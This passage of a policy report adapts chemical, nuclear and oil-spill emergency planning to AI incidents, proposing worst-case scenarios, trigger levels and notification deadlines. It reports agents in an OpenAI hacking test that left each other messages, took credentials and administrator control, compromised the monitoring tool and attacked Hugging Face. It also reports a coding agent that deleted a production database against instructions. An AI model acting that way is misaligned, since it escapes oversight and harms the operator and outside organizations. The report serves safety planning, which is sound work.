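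As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a model would need more computing to reach the Kill Switch Act's threshold. That would keep smaller companies exempt, but it would also let a model of any given capability fall below the threshold sooner, since better algorithms and cheaper hardware would both lower its cost. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly covers a model that passes either 10^26 operations or $100 million, which avoids this weakness but still measures only the computing and money that went into the model.

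The best argument for a computing test is that a company can apply it before training begins. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists early determination among the criteria for reviewing the state's definitions, along with simplicity and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Capability tests do badly on all three. A developer can measure what a model does only once the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. If an emergency plan has to be ready before operation starts, a test that gives its answer months into operation is a poor way to decide who needs one.

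This argument is a reason not to use capability as the only test, but legislators can still take capability into account once there is evidence of it. SB 53 already does so to some extent. Computing power and revenue determine which companies must have a framework, and the framework must then define capability thresholds for their models. A legislator could also extend the duty to any developer whose model proves as capable as those already covered. Some companies would learn of their duty late, but they would otherwise have no duty at all. The chemical directive has a similar mechanism for narrowing its scope, since the European Commission can propose to exclude a substance that could not cause a major accident in practice.

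Revenue is harder to defend as a measure of danger. According to the *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. The concern about cost is reasonable, since a small company may be unable to staff a response team around the clock. But Seveso III doesn't exempt a small chemical firm with 25 tonnes of chlorine. It adjusts some duties to the size of the hazard, and a lighter plan for small AI developers would fit that approach better than no plan. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it might then need to pass further legislation.

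A test based on use would suit the hospital, where the danger depends on which tasks the staff have handed over to the model. It would offer little protection against a prototype that escapes from a laboratory before anyone has put it to use. The law could therefore apply a computing power or capability test to the developer and a use test to the hospital, with each planning for the part of the emergency it can control. This division is an inference from chemical law, and it would cover far more organizations than any of the American tests.

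Supporters of fixed thresholds can reply that lawmakers only need to keep them current, but how well that works depends on who can change them. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law applied to, but lawmakers removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt any of them.

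## Choosing the accidents a plan must cover

A chlorine plant can fail in more ways than its operator could plan for separately. A forklift might puncture a tank, a valve might freeze open, or an earthquake might break every pipe at once. Regulators therefore fix a planning basis, a small set of accidents that represent all the others. Chemical regulators prescribe a worst case, nuclear regulators draw zones around each plant, and oil regulators set a spill volume that the operator must be ready to handle.

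### The worst case for a toxic gas

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), an American operator first finds the single vessel or pipe that holds the most of a toxic gas. It then assumes that all of the gas escapes at ground level within 10 minutes, in a wind of 1.5 metres per second (about walking pace) and air so stable that the cloud hardly thins as it drifts. The operator calculates how far the cloud travels before its concentration falls to the "toxic endpoint", the level below which a short exposure should not cause serious injury. For chlorine the endpoint is 3 parts per million.

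Suppose the largest tank holds 180,000 pounds of chlorine, or about 82 tonnes:

180,000 pounds ÷ 10 minutes = 18,000 pounds per minute

The operator can look up the distance in EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) instead of running a computer model. This tank's release rate falls between the chlorine table's rows for 15,000 and 20,000 pounds per minute. In open country, the distance is 25 miles at the lower rate and more than 25 at the higher one. Operators report anything over 25 miles as 25, so the distance for this tank is 25 miles. Where buildings or trees break up the cloud, the distance is between 12 and 14 miles.

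The operator doesn't have to explain how a tank could empty in 10 minutes or estimate how likely that is. It may count a passive barrier that would survive the accident, such as a building around the tank, but not anything that needs power or a person to work, such as an automatic valve. It may also count a written procedure that limits how much the tank holds. If the operator kept this tank half full, the distance in open country would fall to 19 miles.

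These assumptions are deliberately extreme. At 1.5 metres per second, a cloud would need more than seven hours to cover 25 miles, and the wind would have to keep the same direction throughout. EPA acknowledges that such weather is rare and unlikely to last, and that almost no measurements exist at such distances. It strongly urges communities not to base their emergency plans on the worst case. Local officials can still use the worst-case figure to compare facilities, and a process is exempt from most further duties if the cloud would not reach any place where the public might be and the process has caused no serious off-site harm in the past five years.

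For the planning itself, most operators must add at least one "alternative" scenario for each toxic substance. This scenario must be more likely than the worst case and, if possible, still reach people off site. Typical examples are a split hose or an overfilled tank. The operator may assume ordinary weather and may count safeguards such as automatic valves if they would still work during the accident. For example, if a hose leaks 1,000 pounds per minute and a valve closes after three minutes, 3,000 pounds escape. Spread over 10 minutes, that gives a rate of 300 pounds per minute, which the operator looks up. The operator must be able to substantiate the valve's three-minute closing time.

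The worst-case and alternative scenarios make up for each other's weaknesses. An operator required to analyse only an alternative scenario could choose a mild accident and assume that its safeguards would work. If the law required only the worst case, many towns near a large chlorine tank would get the same 25-mile circle, which is too big to plan for in detail and shows little about what is likely to go wrong.

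### Zones around a nuclear plant

The American nuclear zones come from a wider range of accidents. A joint task force of the NRC and the EPA proposed them in a 1978 study, NUREG-0396. The task force considered accidents ranging from minor releases to a melted reactor core with a failed containment building, and examined how far away people might receive enough radiation to justify protective action. The threshold at the time was a radiation dose of 1 to 5 rem. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

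The task force set the planning zone for direct exposure to the radioactive plume at about 10 miles. People outside that radius would receive less than the threshold dose in the accidents that plants were designed to withstand and in most core melts. In the worst core melts they might receive more, but generally not enough to threaten their lives immediately. The task force also reasoned that the authorities could build on detailed plans for 10 miles if they had to expand the response. The zone for food and water extends to 50 miles because radioactive material that settles on pasture can reach people through milk.

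The planning basis also assumed that a release might begin anywhere from half an hour to a day after the start of the accident. A county that needs two hours to warn its residents could warn them too late if the release begins early, even with a well-drawn zone.

In 2023 the NRC adopted an alternative for small modular reactors and other new designs. Under 10 CFR 50.160 and related changes, an applicant may calculate its own plume zone. The zone is the area where a member of the public could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours and where the authorities would need prompt protective measures worked out in advance. The dose estimate takes into account the likelihood and timing of accidents, the radioactive material released and the weather. For a small enough reactor, the zone may end at the site boundary, in which case the NRC does not require an off-site radiological plan. The large reactors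 now in operation keep their 10-mile and 50-mile zones.

These rules may not last, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026.

Sizing the zone to the reactor makes sense, because a reactor with a small fraction of the usual fuel can't contaminate as large an area. But the size of the plan now depends heavily on the applicant's own calculation. If that calculation is wrong and the zone ends at the fence, the county has no existing radiological plan that it can expand.

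### How much oil

Oil spill planners focus more on how much oil someone will have to collect than on a radius. The Oil Pollution Act defines a tanker's worst case as the loss of its entire cargo in bad weather, and a facility's as the largest foreseeable discharge in bad weather.

For sites with several storage tanks, federal rules give a formula for the size of the spill a plan must cover. The operator adds up the capacity of every tank that lacks an adequate wall or basin to catch a spill, then adds the capacity of the largest tank that has one. A site with four one-million-gallon tanks, two of them without a basin, would plan for three million gallons. Building the missing basins would cut that to one million, which gives the operator a reason to build them.

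An offshore well has no fixed capacity, so the driller estimates how much oil could flow in a day from a blowout, an uncontrolled release from the well, and must describe how it would respond if the well flowed for 30 days. Planners can convert that volume fairly directly into the ships, pumps and floating barriers needed, although BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico showed in 2010 that planning for a large volume does not ensure the oil can be collected.

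### Fukushima and the very unlikely accident

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its operator, TEPCO, had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japanese emergency plans covered 8 to 10 kilometres around a plant. Within about a day of the earthquake, the government extended its evacuation order from 3 kilometres to 10 and then to 20. In April it added the village of Iitate, about 40 kilometres away, because the wind had carried contamination to the northwest. Officials also had to abandon the emergency response centre, which stood about 5 kilometres from the reactors.

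In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but its managers asked for further study instead of building defences.

Planning for a bigger accident can also do harm. Dozens of hospital patients died during or soon after the hurried evacuation around Fukushima. In 2014 the NRC rejected a petition to widen the American 10-mile planning zone to 25 miles. There is still some force in its earlier argument that a good 10-mile plan also helps at 25 miles, whereas a thin 25-mile plan may fail at both distances.

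Another approach is to set a probability below which a plan need not cover an accident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes probability limits that other industries use to judge whether something is safe enough. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public below one in a million per plant-year as "broadly acceptable", and above one in 10,000 as unacceptable. A regulator could use similar limits to decide which accidents to leave out of a plan.

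A limit of one in a million is only as reliable as the probability estimates compared with it, and the chance that the analysts have overlooked something is often far greater than one in a million. TEPCO's experience suggests that operators also have a financial reason to doubt alarming estimates.

After Fukushima, the NRC required American plants to have portable pumps and generators that could keep the fuel cool whatever had disabled the installed equipment. This seems better than either a much larger emergency planning zone or a more precise probability estimate. The operator prepares in detail for a limited set of accidents and keeps some equipment that would help in accidents nobody has specified.

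A probability limit is hardly an option for AI yet. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to determine decisions on their own, and warned that a fixed limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. The incidents of 2026 gave regulators real cases to study, but they were few and mostly discovered late, which makes them a poor basis for calculating frequencies. The prescribed worst case from chemical law is easier to adapt because it needs no probability.

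### What could replace distance

In the chemical and nuclear plans, distance helps to determine whom to warn, how long they have and roughly how many people will need help. An AI operator would need other measures, and plausible ones are speed, the number of running copies, the reach of their permissions and how reversible the damage is. No source proposes this exact set as a planning basis, and the method below for applying it is an inference from the chemical rules and the incidents of 2026.

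An accident's speed matters relative to how quickly the operator can respond. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its test runs, which would have been too slow for an attack that took one hour. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. A regulator could therefore prescribe a speed for plans to assume, as a convention rather than a forecast, much as the chemical rule prescribes 10 minutes.

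The number of copies running at once is the closest equivalent to the contents of the largest tank, but it is hard to decide which copies to count together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, connected vessels count as one process in determining whether a site exceeds the threshold for regulation, and so do separate vessels that one release could involve. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test were formally separate but not in practice. A cautious rule would count all agents on a shared network as one group unless the operator can show that they cannot communicate.

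Permissions determine what those copies can damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's "affordances", the ways it can affect the world, from its permissions, meaning its authority to use them. An agent connected to a payment system, for instance, may have permission only to read the accounts. Stix and colleagues advise operators to give a system only the affordances and permissions its task needs.

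An AI worst case should assume that agents can use every credential they might find on the machines they can reach, whatever their written permissions. The chemical rule gives credit for a written limit on what a tank may hold, which is reasonable because chlorine can't circumvent the limit. But OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their limits and collected credentials that nobody had given them. An AI worst case could still give credit for a true passive barrier, such as a computer with no network connection.

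Stix and colleagues separate two parts of reversibility in their definition of "persistence": how hard it is to keep the system from doing further harm, and how hard it is to stop the harm already under way. They mention a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Stopping such an agent is easy but does not restore the data. A backup would, so an operator's plan should state what the operator can restore as well as what it can switch off.

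### Grading a loss of control

Measures like these would let a regulator grade accidents by size. For loss of control, two recent works attempt this in different ways.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They rated these by persistence and by severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly. From the ratings they derived three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and reaches the highest severity, such as human extinction.

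Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in economic damage. They adjusted for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more.

They concede that economic damage may not be the perfect measure. Because they use the same estimate for both severity and persistence, their graph can't show an accident that does little economic damage but is hard to stop. The Hugging Face attack may have been one. No public estimate puts its cost near $1.4 billion, so it would count as a deviation, even though it is hard to call OpenAI's ten days of containment work easy.

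The costs of the 12 scenarios range from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of them is a deviation. The literature reviewed apparently contains many more concrete descriptions of the end of humanity than of the kind of accident developers had in 2026. An operator writing its first plan also needs smaller scenarios.

Gruetzemacher first asks whether people can regain control. If regaining control would be "extremely costly", responders need a plan to contain the system and then remove the threat. If it would be "impossible", no response can work, and the only useful preparation is to change conditions beforehand so that people could still recover. He covers only catastrophic cases, and the Hugging Face attack was not severe enough to be one.

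He further divides the extremely costly cases into accidental and adversarial losses of control. In an accidental one, nothing is working against the responders. Many agents may be interacting faster than people can supervise them, and automatic circuit breakers can interrupt the process. In an adversarial one, the system adapts to each countermeasure, so responders need a planned series of increasingly strong steps. Three severity classes determine how drastic these steps may be, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks to cutting the power supply. In the highest class, he would accept catastrophic side effects to prevent an existential disaster.

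Most of these measures are for governments to take, since no AI company can switch off a national grid. Still, the distinction between costly and impossible recovery suggests that an operator's plan could be limited to accidents from which recovery is possible, since by definition the others have no response to plan.

Developers could also use the word "impossible" as an excuse not to plan. A developer might classify recovery from the theft of its model weights as impossible because it can't get the copies back, even though it could still warn likely victims and tell the authorities what the model can do. Gruetzemacher argues that better security engineering can make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible in some cases. A regulator could build on this by asking the operator to state what would make recovery possible for each accident it leaves out of its plan.

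### Four draft scenarios

The table below applies the chemical method to the four kinds of AI emergency. The scenarios are illustrations that no regulator has adopted. The nine-day and ten-day figures come from OpenAI's experience in July, and the other worst-case figures are as arbitrary as the 10 minutes in the chemical rule.

| Emergency | Prescribed worst case | More likely alternative | Hard to measure |
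|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A method that defeats every safeguard on the developer's most capable public model spreads online; 10,000 accounts use it for 72 hours before anyone notices | One group gets past the safeguards for a week, until a monitor flags its accounts | How much the answers add to what the users could already do |
| Theft of weights | An outsider copies the most capable model, released or not; the developer finds out after 30 days | The developer notices the copying and cuts the connection before the whole file has left | How many copies exist and who is running them |
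| Loss of control | All agents on a shared network use every credential they can find there and evade the operator's controls for nine days; monitoring on that network fails | About 700 agents attack one outside company; monitoring works and a responder answers the alert | Whether the agents would cooperate, and what they could break into |
| Sudden loss of service | The developer withdraws a whole family of models at the busiest hour, without notice, for ten days | One data centre fails for eight hours | Who depends on the model through other companies' products |

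As in chemical law, the operator could count its automatic safeguards only in the alternative scenario, and it would have to give evidence of how fast they work. OpenAI could use its new 30-minute limit in a plan only after showing that responders meet it at night and that the pause reaches every copy.

The loss-of-control scenario assumes that monitoring fails, because in July agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. The more likely version is close to what happened at Hugging Face. EPA lets a chemical operator base its alternative scenario on an event from its own accident history, and OpenAI now has an accident history too.

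The four worst cases do not specify why the safeguards failed. Stix and colleagues expect that people could lose control through misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and specialists still disagree about how much of the Hugging Face attack was a plain security failure. The operator has to find and stop the agents in either case, so a prescribed scenario lets it prepare before specialists agree on the cause.

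The last column of the table is a more serious obstacle. For misuse, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might be set as a maximum increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Applying it would require an estimate of what the same criminals could have done without the model, which is hard to make because criminals don't take part in controlled trials. If a model is stolen, the developer may never learn how many copies the thief made. If service is lost, the developer can list its direct customers but not the clinics that use another firm's scheduling program built on the model.

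AI capabilities also change faster than chemical storage tanks. A chemical operator must review its analysis at least every five years, and within six months of any change on site that might double or halve the distance a released cloud would travel. A new AI model could change how fast an attack proceeds and which systems it can reach as soon as the developer first runs the model. The developer would have to update the scenario before then, using tests that might underestimate the model's capabilities.

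AI also has no equivalent of a toxic endpoint. The calculation for chlorine can stop at 3 parts per million because toxicologists have some idea of how that concentration affects people. For a system that escapes its operator's control, one workable substitute would be the first unauthorised action on someone else's computer. An investigator can establish this from records, and the threshold would have been reached at Hugging Face on 11 July. But a harmless login and an attack on a hospital would count the same. The threshold is also unsuited to misuse, where the model may never access another computer and the harm may occur months later in a laboratory unknown to the developer.

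## Emergency levels, triggers and first notifications

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were behaving strangely but had to decide for themselves whether that was an emergency. The crew of an American nuclear plant has less to decide, because its emergency plan already lists which readings and events count as an emergency, how serious each one is and whom to call.

### Four levels

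American nuclear plants use four emergency levels. The table combines the definitions in the NRC's *Emergency Classification* with radiation triggers from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed.

| Level | State of the plant | Radiation trigger | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
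| Unusual event | Safety may be getting worse | A release at twice the permitted limit for an hour | Staff get ready; officials hear of the problem |
| Alert | Safety has become substantially worse, or could | Off-site dose above 0.01 rem | Emergency staff stand by; authorities receive current information |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Off-site dose above 0.1 rem | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation report for duty |
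| General emergency | The core is melting or soon will be, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Off-site dose above 1 rem | Authorities begin protective actions that they worked out beforehand |

Radiation outside the site is a late sign of an emergency, so most triggers concern the plant itself. Some are instrument readings, such as the water level above the fuel, and others are events, such as an earthquake that damages safety equipment. A third group is based on the condition of the three barriers that hold the radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling circuit and the containment building. A threat to the cladding or the circuit means an alert, and a threat to any two barriers means a site area emergency. If two barriers have failed and the third is in danger, the plant is in a general emergency.

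The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* requires the operator to agree on these triggers with state and local authorities, obtain the NRC's approval, and then review them with the authorities every year. Once its staff have indications that a trigger has been exceeded, the operator has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The warning system must then be able to reach essentially everyone in the 10-mile zone within about 15 minutes. The operator must also notify the NRC within an hour of the declaration.

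As part of its current rules overhaul, the NRC has proposed to let all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning, which it now offers to small modular reactors and other new designs.

### From a power failure to the sirens

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the pumps that remove the heat run on alternating current. Suppose a storm has cut every outside power line to a plant and all but one of its backup generators have failed. If this lasts 15 minutes, the plant declares an alert. The times below are invented, but the triggers come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance.

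Suppose a nuclear plant's last generator stops at 14:00, leaving it without any alternating current. Fifteen minutes in that state triggers a site area emergency, so the emergency director must declare one by 14:15, or earlier if the power clearly won't return in time. The plant then notifies the state and the surrounding counties by 14:30.

At 15:00 engineers report that repairs will take all night. According to the plant's analysis, it can cope without alternating current for four hours, until 18:00. The trigger for a general emergency is that power is unlikely to return by then, so the director declares one by 15:15, although the core is still intact. The plant notifies the state by 15:30. If officials immediately decide to warn the public, the sirens will have sounded across the zone by about 15:45. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024) tells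 residents to expect sirens and then instructions from government officials.

The warning comes more than two hours before the plant's coping time runs out because the trigger depends on a forecast. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells directors to forecast realistically and not to delay a declaration to wait for a repair that will probably fail.

### Why operators agree on triggers beforehand

Declaring an emergency brings in the regulator and the press and may frighten thousands of people, while somebody in the control room usually thinks the problem is nearly fixed. An operator who can choose when to declare therefore has a reason to keep waiting. With an agreed trigger, the operator only has to establish whether the plant has passed it. Under the federal rule, the 15 minutes are not a "grace period" for restoring the plant and avoiding a declaration.

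The Nuclear Energy Institute allows one exception. A plant need not declare an emergency if a control-room operator corrects a fast-moving problem before the director has finished classifying it. This prevents some needless alarms, but it also leaves some temptation to delay classification.

Triggers can fail by raising false alarms. In January 2020, phones across Ontario received an official alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear station. There was no incident, but the authorities took nearly two hours to send a correction to the same phones. If people evacuate for a false alarm, some may be hurt, and the next alarm will have less effect.

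The institute therefore accepts only readings that staff have verified, for instance against a second instrument. But staff can also doubt a correct reading. During the Three Mile Island accident, hydrogen burned inside the containment building and the recorded pressure jumped. Staff largely attributed the jump to an electrical fault. The institute now advises against triggers such as "off-scale high", because a crew can't easily distinguish that reading from a broken instrument. Under its guidance, a plant must also declare an alert if the control room cannot read a vital measurement for 15 minutes during a major reactor disturbance.

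### What would trigger an AI emergency?

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. It reported that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and that experts did not agree on the best warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. A model might also behave differently in a test than in use.

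For detection, they recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. They also want standardised benchmarks for warning signs and more information sharing, including about where large amounts of computing power are located. For escalation, they ask developers to write clear protocols and practise them regularly. They say governments should consider mandatory reporting and should set up channels for employees to raise concerns safely. Such channels seem useful given reports that OpenAI executives pressed staff to keep quiet about the German wiki.

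These recommendations describe what a trigger scheme needs but don't provide one. A nuclear engineer can calculate how long a core will survive without cooling, but nobody can calculate what an agent will do after it finds a way onto the internet. The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI triggers need not wait for better science, because the agents did observable things, such as taking administrator control of a service, that people could recognise as unauthorised without any theory.

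The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale of warnings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments. Signs of Level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A government could use this scale to follow a trend over months, but it would help an on-call responder much less, because someone looking at a single alert can't see a pattern across deployments.

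Two other nuclear rules would transfer well, though applying them to AI is an inference. Under the first, planned work that sets off a trigger requires no declaration as long as the work proceeds as planned. The authorisation of OpenAI's hacking test would not by itself have ruled out a declaration on 27 June, because the test plan did not include agents leaving each other messages. Under the second, if a radioactive release began at an unknown time, staff must assume that it has lasted long enough to meet the trigger, unless they have data to the contrary. A developer that finds an intruding agent could likewise assume that the agent has been there for some time.

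The four-level scheme below for loss of control is illustrative, and no regulator or company has adopted it. Any one of the triggers in a level's row would be enough to reach that level.

| Level | Observable triggers | Automatic action | First call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unusual event | An agent contacts the internet or another agent by a route its task does not permit; monitoring of a running agent stops for 15 minutes | Pause that run and keep its records | The developer's duty officer |
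| 2. Alert | An agent uses a credential from outside its task or takes administrator control of an internal system; a Level 1 trigger recurs after a repair; responders cannot explain an alarm within 30 minutes | Pause all runs of the same kind | A senior executive and a named government contact |
| 3. Serious emergency | An agent acts without authorisation on another organization's computer; agents gain access to the monitoring system | Stop the model on every connected network | The affected organization and the government contact, within 15 minutes |
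| 4. General emergency | Copies run where the developer cannot stop them; agents interfere with a hospital, power grid or similar service | Carry out the full shutdown plan | All authorities named in the plan, which decide whether to warn the public |

Under this scheme, the message board and unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would have been a Level 1 event. The second message board, on 27 June, would have raised the level to 2 if the May discovery had led to a repair. Otherwise, the takeover of an internal service on 5 July would have raised it. Either way, OpenAI would have had to pause all its hacking tests at least six days before the agents reached Hugging Face.

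That result is limited evidence for the scheme, because it is easy to write triggers for an accident that has already happened. The triggers might also go off constantly, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to steal credentials. They work only if the developer has defined exactly which machines and credentials belong to the test. Misuse, stolen weights and loss of service would need separate triggers.

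### Enough time to respond

A trigger is useful only if it leaves time to act. Measured from the start of the accident, the condition is:

detection time + decision time + containment time < time until the harm becomes serious

Even the nuclear time limits don't always ensure that people are warned before the danger reaches them. The limits allow a total of 45 minutes before the public is warned, but in the fastest accident in the 1978 planning basis, the release begins after 30 minutes. A cloud moving at walking pace would take about three hours to reach the edge of the 10-mile zone, but people living beside the plant's fence would not have that extra time.

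If we assume that the Hugging Face accident began with the first foothold on 11 July, and that the harm became serious once the agents had administrator control of several clusters, OpenAI had just under 13 hours to detect and contain the attack. Containment here means only stopping the attacking runs. OpenAI took nine days, or about 216 hours, to learn that its agents were responsible, so detection alone took more than 16 times as long as the time available for the whole response.

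On 19 July, the first shutdowns came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. If an alarm had sounded at the first foothold and OpenAI had responded just as fast, it would have had at most 7 hours and 26 minutes left to stop the remaining runs, which might have been enough.

But on 19 July itself, OpenAI had an alarm and still failed the condition. The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster before the first shutdown began. If that access counts as serious harm, OpenAI was too slow even when the accident is timed from the alarm, which is generous to the company. Better detection would not have helped unless OpenAI also decided faster. Its new 30-minute limit would cut most of the delay, provided that the pause then takes effect quickly. If an attack needs only an hour, the limit would leave half an hour for detection and containment together.

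The same condition applies to governments, whose decisions take time. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation must come early enough for countries to help contain an incident, and proposes eight criteria to check in sequence. A government cannot escalate that early if it hears of an incident only after the developer has finished investigating.

### How soon must the operator tell someone?

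The deadlines in AI law are much longer than the nuclear ones. The table includes the rule for American public companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists that rule among the general laws that can apply to an AI incident.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 15 minutes; 1 hour for the NRC | Declaration of the emergency, itself due within 15 minutes of the indications | State and local authorities; the NRC |
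| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Illinois act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | For the 72 hours, facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General; for imminent risk, appropriate authorities |
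| New York RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm, for example to health or property | The company learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
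| US public companies | 4 business days | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | The public |

The Illinois figures come from a summary of the act in the National Law Review. The European code is voluntary and binds only the companies that sign it. Some members of Congress have proposed 48 hours.

When a clock starts can matter as much as how long it runs. The nuclear clock starts when the indications are available to the plant's operators, even if they haven't understood them. None of the AI clocks starts until the company has discovered or come to believe something, so none would have shortened the nine days before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. Illinois does start its clock at a reasonable belief, which makes it harder for a developer to gain time by investigating further. A nuclear operator that discovers an undeclared emergency after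 it is over should report it to the NRC within an hour, whereas OpenAI took almost four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

### A call or a report

A nuclear plant has half an hour to make an emergency call, while California allows 15 days for a report. These deadlines are only partly comparable because the two messages serve different purposes. An emergency call goes to someone who can still act on the accident, so it can be short and partly wrong as long as it is early. A report for the record goes to an agency that wants to understand what happened, so it should be accurate, and a few days' delay does little harm.

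In the Medicare case, OpenAI confused the call with the report and delayed the call until it could write the report. California's law gives developers less reason to wait, because it requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Developers may amend the report later.

California's 24-hour rule comes closest to an emergency call, but it applies only when there is a risk of death or serious injury. It also leaves the developer to work out which authority to notify. A nuclear emergency plan identifies the officials to notify by title and agency, and it must include a way for them to check that the message is genuine. An AI company would need something similar. Otherwise, if it wrote to an agency's public inbox to report that an AI agent had broken into the agency's systems, staff could easily mistake the message for a scam.

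### Vague definitions and near misses

Reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. According to the National Law Review, Illinois counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and California's law contains the same condition. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the Hugging Face attack. It could still qualify under another heading, such as deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a company's lawyers could dispute that until after the 15-day deadline had passed. The European code has a simpler category for this case, the serious cybersecurity breach.

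Merken and Scarcella found no general duty in American law to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell anyone. Under such rules, OpenAI could have kept its May and June discoveries to itself, although they were the most important warnings.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the definition of such an incident could cause years of dispute. She cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. In her view, a workable reporting duty needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and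 confidentiality rules. Limiting the duty to "deployed" models would also have become a problem within weeks, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

The argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports and might discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both found incidents by searching their old records, and a company that had to publish every oddity might search less thoroughly. This is a good reason not to make all near misses public, but it is a weak objection to reporting them confidentially to a regulator. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, so it could add a short, confidential notice for near misses without exposing the company that files it. The trigger could be an observable event, such as an agent reaching the internet from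 a sealed test, which would leave less room for dispute than the word "critical".

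## Shutdown, containment and keeping services running

An alarm helps only if the operator has the means to respond. US oil spill law requires operators to arrange response resources in advance, in set amounts and with set arrival times. AI developers face few comparable requirements, though the EU AI Act will require a way to stop high-risk systems.

### Equipment under contract

US Coast Guard rules require terminals that move oil to and from ships to have enough floating barriers, recovery devices and storage available, by contract or a similar arrangement, to handle their worst-case spill as far as practicable. Some of the equipment must work in water no more than six feet deep, because skimmers built for the open sea are of little use near a beach.

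The equipment comes in three tiers. If a terminal in a busy port discovers a spill at 08:00 on Monday, its plan must provide for notifying the contractor by 08:30. The first tier must be able to set out within two hours of that call and arrive by 14:00. The second tier is due by 14:00 on Tuesday and the third by 14:00 on Wednesday. In most other waters, each tier has six more hours to arrive.

The Coast Guard caps the amount of equipment an operator must contract for because it accepts that one company can contract for only a limited amount. An operator that needs more than the cap must also identify specific additional equipment, but needs no contract for it. This additional equipment must equal twice the cap or the remaining gap, whichever is less. For example, if the cap were 10,000 barrels a day, a terminal that needed 25,000 would contract for 10,000 and identify another 15,000. A terminal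 that needed 50,000 would contract for 10,000 and identify another 20,000, leaving 20,000 with no named source.

The arrival times are also planning criteria, and the Code of Federal Regulations states that they "are not performance standards". An operator does not break the rule merely because its skimmers arrive late in a storm.

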